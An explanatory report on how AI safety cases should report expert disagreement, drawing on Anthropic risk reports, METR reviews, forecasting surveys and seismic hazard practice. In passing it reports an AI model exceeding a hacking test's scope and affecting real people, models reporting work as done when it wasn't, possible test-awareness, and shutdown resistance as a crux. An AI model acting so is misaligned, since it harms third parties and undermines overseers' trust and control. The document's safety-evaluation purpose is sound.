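# Reporting expert disagreement and dissent in AI safety cases

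## Why AI safety cases depend on expert judgment, and three ways to report disagreement

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Aerospace firms, carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it too. In the last few years, AI developers, governments and academics have begun working on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

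AI safety cases rely on expert judgment at many points because the models are new and there is little or no past evidence on the threats that worry people most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Experts disagree, and their estimates sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more. The authors therefore have to decide whether to report a position everyone accepts, a figure calculated from all the estimates, or the spread of views. Reviewers have to decide how much weight to give a minority view.

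### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases at AISI* (UK AI Security Institute, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an AI assistant that anyone with a free account can use.

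The objective in their sketch is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities stay below certain "red lines". As evidence, the developer offers test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave, a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities, and the results of the expert consultation that set the red lines. The scope includes an expiry condition, which requires the developer to write a new case once improvements to the system use up a stated buffer. A reviewer then checks the document, and a board or a regulator decides.

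Tests cannot directly measure a risk as low as one in ten million a year. Testers can show that a model fails at a set of dangerous tasks, but someone must then judge whether failing at them means the risk is that low. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases rely too heavily on this step. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. AI developers have mostly argued from tests of the finished model. If the criticism is right, their safety cases also depend heavily on the judgment of whoever interprets those tests.

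A company's risk report serves much the same purpose as a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes how the company's Claude models might contribute to four kinds of catastrophe, what the models can do and what safeguards exist, and it ends each part with a rating in words. The rating is "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by the models themselves, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The report covers all of the company's models and activities together, whereas a standard safety case covers one system in one setting.

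The August 2026 edition looks even more like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) sets out eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, each based on a different line of evidence, but their wording is weaker ("unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two). Together they can support the stronger claim only if the lines of evidence are reasonably independent, and whether they are is itself a matter of judgment.

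### Where judgment enters

First, someone has to estimate how likely the threat is. In its February report, Anthropic called the threat from new chemical and biological weapons "inherently uncertain", and estimating it means combining guesses about who would attempt an attack, what they lack, and how much of that a model would provide.

Safeguards raise a different difficulty because they can depend on people as much as on software. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a developer will switch its system off within a day of the main safety claim becoming false. To put a probability on that, an evaluator must forecast whether executives would follow the emergency protocol when doing so would cost the company money. For such forecasts, the paper proposes the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see one another's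 answers between rounds. It suggests the same method for estimating how likely a defeater (a stated reason to doubt part of the case) is to be true.

Test results also need interpreting, and two experts can draw different conclusions from the same clean result. If a team of hired attackers fails to break a safeguard, that is reassuring only to the extent that the attackers were capable and motivated, which AISI says a safety case must argue separately. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

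Experts who agree about how dangerous a model is can still disagree about whether it has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger precautions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of AI automating research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

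### Disagreement, dissent and chance

Disagreement is a difference between experts' judgments on the same question. Dissent is a stated objection, by a participant or a reviewer, to a conclusion that others have adopted. Either can occur without the other. Two experts may give quite different estimates and both endorse a release because both estimates fall under the limit. A reviewer may have no competing estimate but still object that the argument is unsound. For example, METR dissented in its original review of the February report, objecting that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

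Expert disagreement also has to be distinguished from chance variation, which further study will not remove. In a 2026 hacking exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. Even someone who knew the model's exact rate of such behavior could not predict which of the next 43 runs would go wrong.

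The exact rate is unknown, though. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 35%. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and a few hundred more runs would shrink it. But more runs of the same exercise would not settle the larger epistemic question of how often the model would do such things in ordinary use with its safeguards on. When experts disagree, it is usually about questions like this.

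### How far apart the experts are

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing panel in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Two experts who agreed about the risk at each speed could therefore give overall estimates that differ several-fold because they expected different speeds. The panel's written reasons show another disagreement. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the toll reached 10% of humanity, which would make a catastrophe of that size less likely.

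Other recent figures are far higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. Those who rated the risk from dangerous AI capabilities gave an average 21.5% chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years, or about 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. Much of the gap between these figures and the 1% above probably comes from the questions, since a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

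The 21.5% has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Individual answers must have been considerably more spread out, so a reader who took the interval for the range of expert opinion would overestimate how much the experts agreed.

The best figures on the spread of expert opinion are older. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed 1,321 of the answers, all to one question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of these answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was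 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about the risk even though humans disagree about it. A safety case drafted with a model's help, or a poll of models in place of people, is therefore likely to understate the disagreement.

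Individual experts are also uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed earlier forecasts by the same institute's panel on a wide range of AI questions. They found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. A list of best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the total uncertainty.

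Probabilities of catastrophe are a long way from the claims inside a safety case, and here a list that AISI drew up in 2024 is more useful. Under the heading "The disagreements are wide!" the institute named five questions on which researchers differed:

- Will sufficiently capable models try to subvert the techniques meant to control them and make them safe?
- Can methods in which AI helps people to supervise other AI keep working once the supervised models are superhuman?
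- Is stronger verification, such as mathematical proof of safety, practical for frontier models?
- Will model performance level off before severe risks become possible?
- How much formal structure should an AI safety case have?

There is newer evidence on the first and fourth of these questions. On the first, Mythos 5's conduct in the hacking exercise makes it harder to treat unsanctioned action by a model as hypothetical, though going outside the scope of a test is not the same as plotting against safety measures. On the fourth, performance clearly did not stop at its 2024 level, since by late 2026 METR found it plausible that models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The second and third concern whether whole families of safety methods can work at all, so a developer who relies on one of those methods has to take a position on that question.

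### Consensus, aggregate and range

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a new model, released with its planned safeguards, will give decisive help in a mass-casualty attack within a year. They answer 1%, 2% and 12%. The company has said it will not release a model if the chance is above 4%. (All these numbers are invented.)

A consensus is a single position that all three experts will accept. After a day of discussion, they might all agree to a figure of 3%, with the third expert moving furthest from their original estimate. Or they might agree only on "at least 1%", which fits every estimate but doesn't settle whether the model is above or below the limit. They may also find no position that all three will accept.

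Experts don't need to agree on an aggregate, because an analyst calculates it from their estimates. The simple mean of the three estimates is 5%, which none of the experts gave. The median is 2%, and other formulas for pooling probabilities would give other results.

The estimates range from 1% to 12%, and a report in this form gives each one with the reasons for it. The report need not include every opinion its authors hear. In seismic hazard analysis, which has long used this form of report, a view must withstand technical challenge to be included. By that standard, the 12% estimate would stay only if the third expert could defend it.

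A board now has to decide whether to release the model. A member who reads only the consensus figure of 3% will conclude that the risk is within the 4% limit, while one who reads only the mean of 5% will conclude that it is above the limit. A member who reads all three estimates learns that two experts put the risk under the limit and one puts it at three times the limit. That member still has no single number to compare with the limit, and will want to know what the third expert has noticed, or got wrong, before voting.

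## Collecting judgments and finding out what the experts disagree about

A board member who sees estimates of 1%, 2% and 12% will ask why the third expert differs. How the company collected the estimates determines whether anyone can answer. If the experts discussed their estimates before writing them down, the third may have lowered theirs to 4%, and the board would never hear of the 12%. If each expert emailed only a number, the 12% is on record, but nobody can tell whether the third expert knows something alarming about the model or just interpreted "decisive help" more loosely than the others.

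### The order of work

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, with their reasons. Details vary, but for a safety case the work goes roughly like this:

1. Fix the question and the threshold before anyone answers. That means the event, the period, the model, the safeguards and the figure that would change the decision.
2. Have each expert answer alone and in writing.
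3. Ask for a probability, the reasons for it, and what would change it.
4. Show everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
5. Let the experts revise, again in private.
6. Keep both rounds, and show both to reviewers.

The Delphi method follows this pattern, and so does the IDEA protocol, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Experts on an IDEA panel discuss their first answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they aren't asked to agree.

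Defining the question precisely usually takes the most effort. A useful test is whether two people who knew everything that later happened could still disagree about whether the event had occurred. "Decisive help in a mass-casualty attack" fails this test. "An attack that kills at least 1,000 people, in which the attackers used the model to solve a problem that had stopped them" is better, though it still leaves some room for disagreement.

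The answer scale also has to fit the company's limit. If the limit is 4%, a form that offers only "under 10%" and "over 10%" won't distinguish an expert who thinks 1%, which is below the limit, from one who thinks 9%, which is above it. The company should write its limit down early so that it can't change it after seeing the answers. It needn't print the limit on the form, where it may bias the answers.

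Keeping both rounds lets reviewers see how the estimates changed, which is also evidence. If the third expert drops from 12% to 5% after reading about a laboratory trial they hadn't known of, the change reflects new information. If they give no new reason for the drop, a reviewer should wonder what happened in the discussion.

### How groups come to agree too much

People will go along with a group even when they can see that it is wrong. In the experiments that Asch (1955) describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, students said which of three lines matched a fourth after several of Asch's accomplices had given the same wrong answer aloud. People working alone almost never get this task wrong, but the students followed the group in about 37% of their answers. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level.

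In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) repeated the task with variations. Participants conformed less when they answered anonymously, and much less when they had written down their own answer before hearing anyone else's. This is good evidence for collecting each expert's answer privately before they hear the others'.

Seeing other people's answers can make estimates converge, even when nobody applies pressure. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row. Some saw no one else's answers, some saw the average and some saw every answer. The students who saw others' answers gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but their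 collective estimates did not become more accurate. In a safety case, a reader would probably take the narrow spread and high confidence as signs that the experts knew the answer.

However, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that groups' estimates improved when every member had equal influence, because people who were further from the truth revised more. In groups arranged around one well-connected member, the estimates drifted toward that person's belief, right or wrong. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi and counted 12 studies in which Delphi panels beat a plain average of individual answers, two in which they did worse and two in which they tied.

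What the experts see between rounds seems to matter a good deal. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's averages and others the group's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were more often improvements. So repeated rounds are probably worth having if the experts exchange arguments, and risky if they mostly exchange averages or if their boss is in the room. All these experiments used questions with answers that someone could check, but estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe can rarely be checked.

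### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests, so they could no longer show that a model was below this threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

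The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level ("L4") researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely (a chance above 50%), and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted only the five who had not said "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the model being a replacement, such as that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the original split, but its summary says that "0 of 16" participants believed the model could be made into a replacement. The February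 risk report leaves out the split and says only that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold "as defined".

That was inaccurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question during the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true. But a misread question is a reason to set an answer aside or ask again, and Anthropic had counted this one as a "no". METR proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR dropped the point from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

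METR had several other objections to the survey and rated two of them as significant. One was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% gave the same answer. This alone is enough to invalidate the inference from the survey to a "very low" risk, because sixteen people who each believed there was a 40% chance would have produced a result of 0 of 16.

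The other concerned calibration, meaning whether people's stated beliefs match how things turn out. METR doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its experience with randomized trials. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

METR considered its remaining objections to the survey minor. The survey's title referred to the safety level it was meant to help rule out, and the table containing the key question was labeled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Either could have biased staff toward a reassuring answer. The risk report also slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements.

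Sixteen is also a small sample. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude, so it can reach more people. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had truly answered no, up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic deliberately mixed people from general research and infrastructure roles with heavier users of the model. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do.

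METR also called the selective follow-up a minor issue. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than on a form, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The issue may be more serious than METR rated it, because even if nobody felt pressure, Anthropic looked for mistakes only among the worrying answers, so the follow-up could only lower their number. Nobody checked whether some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, for instance by imagining a senior researcher.

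METR recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample and a better description of how long participants had used the model. Asking all 16 participants again with a clearer definition would have fixed the lopsided follow-up, and publishing their answers from before and after would have shown readers how much the clarification changed them.

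### How Anthropic ran its later surveys

In April 2026 Anthropic asked 18 staff a similar question about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic published these figures without revising them. It said it suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower the figures, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but that it had not held one this time.

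This was better reporting, and it also shows how much the follow-up had changed the February result. The first answers barely moved between February and April, from 5 of 16 (31%) to 5 of 18 (28%), assuming that the April groups did not overlap. Anyone comparing the two headline results would think that opinion had moved from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18.

Anthropic described the April survey results as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that this was the wrong test. To rule the capability out, the results would have to be inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and they aren't. The objection seems right about the survey, but Anthropic said it based its conclusion mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model.

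The same system card included a productivity survey. Staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean was about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that it is unclear what this figure means. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be as well off without its AI tools if every technical employee did four hours of work for each hour they do now. Anthropic estimated that research progress as a whole had sped up by less than a factor of two, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. METR later said it suspected the staff's estimates were too high, and Anthropic printed that comment in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

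The sections on AI research in that card and in the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do not report any new survey on replacing staff. Both base the conclusion mainly on Anthropic's own daily use of the models. In June Anthropic supported this with examples of failures from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of those uses the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. Outsiders can weigh such examples more easily than a colleague's opinion, but the examples don't show how many colleagues disagree with the conclusion. In April Anthropic described that conclusion as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, and admitted that the basis for it was hard to make clear to others. Because only one person's judgment is on record, readers can't tell whether any staff disagreed.

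### Four causes of disagreement

If the third expert still says 12% after the second round, there are four likely causes, and each calls for a different response. It makes sense to check them in order because the first is the easiest to fix.

The experts may have read the question differently. Anthropic largely explained its five outlying answers this way, and the confusion over "four times as productive" is another example. To find out, the authors should ask each expert to restate the question in their own words and describe a borderline case that would count. If the readings differ, the authors should rewrite the question and put it to everyone again, including the people whose answers looked fine. They should not average the old answers, because the experts were answering different questions.

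Experts may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because it also had its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. The remedy is to share the evidence and ask the experts again. If the authors can't share it because it is secret or would help an attacker, their report should say which experts saw what, since an estimate made after seeing confidential test results is a different kind of evidence from one made without them.

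Experts with the same evidence can still have different causal models, or ideas of how one thing would lead to another. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. In April Anthropic acknowledged the possibility but called it "unlikely by default". It reasoned that AI research already uses so much talent and computing power that a dramatic speed-up would take either very broad abilities or specialized ones that were extreme and consistently useful.

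More discussion of the same survey would not settle a dispute like that, but the authors can write out each side's reasoning step by step, mark where the two sides disagree, and look for something measurable that they would predict differently. METR suggested tracking how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much companies spend on each input to AI research. Until such measurements exist, the report should give an estimate under each model, so that readers who find one model more plausible know which number to use.

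Finally, experts can agree on the probability but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. An expert who believes the risk is 2% and finds that outrageous may report 12% to make sure the board acts, while one who thinks the product is worth a 2% risk may report a lower number. The authors can ask for the probability on its own, then ask what limit the expert would set and why. More evidence won't resolve a disagreement about the limit. The board or the regulator has to decide the limit, and should state and defend it openly. The experts' views on the limit are still worth recording, separately from their probabilities.

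Disagreements often have several of these causes at once, so it is useful to estimate how much each contributes. For example, rewording a question might lower an estimate from 12% to 8% but leave a real dispute about the remaining difference.

### Cruxes, and an experiment in closing the gap

A crux is a question whose answer would move the disagreeing parties' estimates closer together or further apart. The first and third of the invented experts are 11 percentage points apart, at 1% and 12%. Suppose the company plans to test whether novices using the model can complete a difficult laboratory procedure. The first expert gives the novices a 10% chance of success, and would raise their 1% estimate to 5.5% if the novices succeeded and lower it to 0.5% if they failed. The third gives them an 80% chance, and would move from 12% to 14% if they succeeded and to 4% if they failed.

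| Result of the trial | First expert | Third expert | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the trial | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| Novices succeed | 5.5% | 14% | 8.5 points |
| Novices fail | 0.5% | 4% | 3.5 points |

The gap narrows whatever the result, because the two experts expect different results but would draw fairly similar conclusions from them. If they had both given success the same probability, the gap might have shrunk after one result, but it would have grown after the other. On average it would have stayed at 11 points, as long as the first expert's estimate remained the lower one. So to find a trial that will bring experts together, the authors should ask each expert how likely each result is and what they would conclude from it.

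In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a much larger disagreement, over the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, including human extinction or a collapse that left the world's population or economy tiny for a million years. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and two experts in the field. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

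The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's estimate had been about 250 times the skeptics', and after two months it was still about 170 times as high. Little of that change came from the debate, since many of the participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

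The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that a model could survive on its own outside human control, including by resisting shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a 5% reduction. But the question left unclear what counted as resisting shutdown. It might be enough for a model to copy itself across several cloud accounts, or it might have to break into secured computing clusters, which is far harder. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

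Misunderstanding and lack of effort don't seem to explain the result. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. They differed mainly over causal models: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences rested on different starting assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

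How far apart the two groups were also depended on the question. When they were asked instead about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some skeptics also regarded even a 1% risk as high, so they might have supported many of the same precautions as the concerned group.

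Not every panel will disagree this stubbornly. The institute chose people because they disagreed, and it found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Each participant also had ten allies, and Asch found that even one ally makes it much easier to hold out. On a company's panel, a single dissenter may face several colleagues, and the risk is that they give in too easily. If such a panel moves from estimates of 12% and 1% to a shared 3% in one afternoon, a reviewer should ask to see the first-round answers.

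Most of the questions from 2023 will not resolve until 2030. Another possible crux comes from the institute's 2026 panel survey, in which experts' estimates depended heavily on the speed of AI progress up to 2030. Experts who disagree mainly about speed will know by the end of the decade who was right about it.

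## Deciding which views are technically defensible: the procedure used in seismic hazard analysis

When experts still disagree after discussion, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, someone has to decide which of their views belong in the safety case. Seismologists have worked on this problem for about forty years. Their estimates of the yearly chance of violent shaking at a nuclear plant depend on rare events and disputed models, and the plant's owner has to defend the estimate before a regulator. American seismologists developed their current procedure after two large 1980s studies of the same plants produced different estimates.

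### The Livermore and EPRI studies

A seismic hazard analysis estimates the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It needs a description of the faults and zones that produce earthquakes, including how often each produces earthquakes of a given size. It also needs a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking at the site from an earthquake's size and distance. Engineers usually express the shaking as a peak acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

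In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. At the NRC's suggestion, the power companies funded a second study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of those sites.

NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes how differently the two teams treated their experts. Livermore sent written questionnaires to 11 experts on earthquake sources and 5 on ground motion. It held no workshops and did not encourage the experts to discuss their answers with one another. EPRI formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave them all the same data and brought them together in workshops. EPRI's own project staff handled ground motion.

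Livermore's mean estimates were systematically higher than EPRI's in the range that matters most for plant safety, between one chance in 10,000 and one in a million per year. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to decide how to use the two studies for its own sites, and its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) compares their median estimates. The table gives the average ratio of Livermore's median to EPRI's for shaking of 0.2g, with and without Livermore's ground-motion expert number 5 (DOE identified the experts only by number).

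| Sites | With expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nuclear sites | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Sites on soil | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| Sites on rock | 2.24 | 1.29 |

A few sites with very large ratios raise these averages. At the middle site, the ratio was 1.67 with expert 5 and 1.06 without, so leaving out that expert nearly closed the gap between the medians.

Expert 5 had a larger effect on the upper end of the distribution, and therefore on the mean. DOE measured the spread by dividing the 85th percentile by the median. This ratio was about 3.5 for EPRI, 7.2 for Livermore without expert 5, and 11.2 for Livermore with expert 5. If the estimates roughly followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, EPRI's mean would be about twice its median, and Livermore's would be about 6 times its median without expert 5 and about 15 times with expert 5.

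This happened because Livermore paired every source expert with every ground-motion expert, so expert 5's model entered a fifth of the calculations. Suppose four models imply a yearly chance of one in 100,000 and the fifth implies one in 1,000. The mean of the five is about one in 4,800, which is 21 times the figure from the other four. At DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the highest 21 of Livermore's 2,750 simulated hazard curves accounted for about half of the mean. The highest curve implied a one-in-eight yearly chance of shaking above 0.25g, in a region that rarely has strong earthquakes.

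Expert 5 was only part of the explanation. Seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter relationship, log N = a − bm, to describe how often a zone produces earthquakes. Here N is the number of earthquakes, m is their magnitude, a sets the overall level, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. An expert who lowers b must also lower a to keep matching the recorded number of small earthquakes, but Livermore had asked its experts for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each, without linking the two.

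Suppose an expert's best guess for b is 1.0, but the expert thinks b might be 0.8. If the analyst lowers b to 0.8 and leaves a alone, the predicted number of magnitude-7 earthquakes rises 25-fold. If the analyst also adjusts a to keep the predicted number at magnitude 3.75 the same, the rise is about 4.5-fold. Livermore's questions had allowed many of the extreme combinations of a and b.

Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993. It interviewed the source experts in person, showed them the earthquake record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that the revisions cut the mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30. The new source estimates alone cut it by a factor of about 5, although those experts had mostly become less uncertain and had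 hardly changed their preferred values. They told Livermore that they were more comfortable with the new questions. Much of the excess in the first study's means came from the questionnaire, but a reader of that study would have attributed it to the experts' opinions about earthquakes.

Meanwhile, the people who had to use the original results disagreed about expert 5. One draft of DOE's guidelines left the expert out, and a later draft restored them. A reviewer objected that the reinstatement raised a key design figure by 25 to 40 percent. In its published position, DOE told sites to use Livermore's median curves without expert 5. The expert's model may well have been wrong, but the people deciding whether to include it were writing guidelines years after the experts had given their answers. The expert needed to defend the model to the other experts before anyone calculated a mean.

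### The committee and its 1997 guidance

In 1993 NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). They first asked it to reconcile the two studies but changed the task after the work began, according to the National Academies panel that reviewed it. The committee decided that recommending a better method would be more useful than working out which study was right.

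*Recommendations for PSHA* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) presents the committee's results. According to the abstract on NRC's site, the committee's most important conclusion was that differences between hazard studies came from procedure. The committee also criticized earlier studies for dealing "awkwardly or not at all" with outlier experts. It defined an outlier as someone whose interpretation differs greatly from the rest of the panel's and lacks good support in logic or data. Both conditions are needed, because a well-supported interpretation can differ from everyone else's and still be right. NRC adds that nobody should exclude an outlying interpretation merely because they dislike the result.

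The 1997 guidance aimed to represent the center, body and range of the views of the informed technical community, meaning the views that specialists in general would hold if they had studied the same data and gone through the same discussions. Nobody can survey this hypothetical community, and the phrase makes it tempting to weight each model by its number of supporters, so that a model with a few supporters gets a few percent of the weight.

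NRC has since changed the aim to representing the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. Under this wording, evaluators keep a model only if it survives challenge, regardless of how many experts support it. They still have to look at everything the wider community has proposed, because otherwise they could miss an unpopular model that is right.

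### How a study works today

The current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), separates roles that Livermore's questionnaires had combined. A resource expert presents data, such as a region's earthquake catalogue, and explains its weaknesses without arguing for an interpretation. A proponent expert argues for a particular model and answers objections to it. The evaluators question both, decide what to keep, and build the final hazard model, which they must defend as their own. A peer review panel follows the work from the start. The sponsor pays for the study and may observe it, but may not influence the technical judgments.

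One person can do two of these jobs if everyone knows which one that person is doing at the time. An evaluator who has published a model may step out of the role to argue for it, then must return to being impartial. An evaluator who can't stop favoring their own model has to leave the team. NRC reports that some evaluators who had published models pointed out weaknesses in them and even proposed leaving them out.

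The most thorough studies have at least three workshops, usually lasting three to five days each:

1. At the first, the evaluators identify the questions that most affect the result, and resource experts present the available data.
2. At the second, proponents of rival models argue for them in front of one another and the evaluators.
3. At the third, the evaluators present a preliminary model, and the peer reviewers challenge it directly.

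In the first stage, which NRC calls evaluation, the evaluators examine all the relevant data, models and methods. In the second stage, integration, they build a single model that represents what is defensible. They do most of this in working meetings between and after the workshops. The documentation must cover the data they rejected as well as the data they used, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation.

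Preliminary results can bias the evaluators, especially if they see that a result is just above what a plant was built to withstand. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only as ratios to a reference case. An AI company could do the same, so that nobody adjusting an estimate knows whether the current total is above the company's limit.

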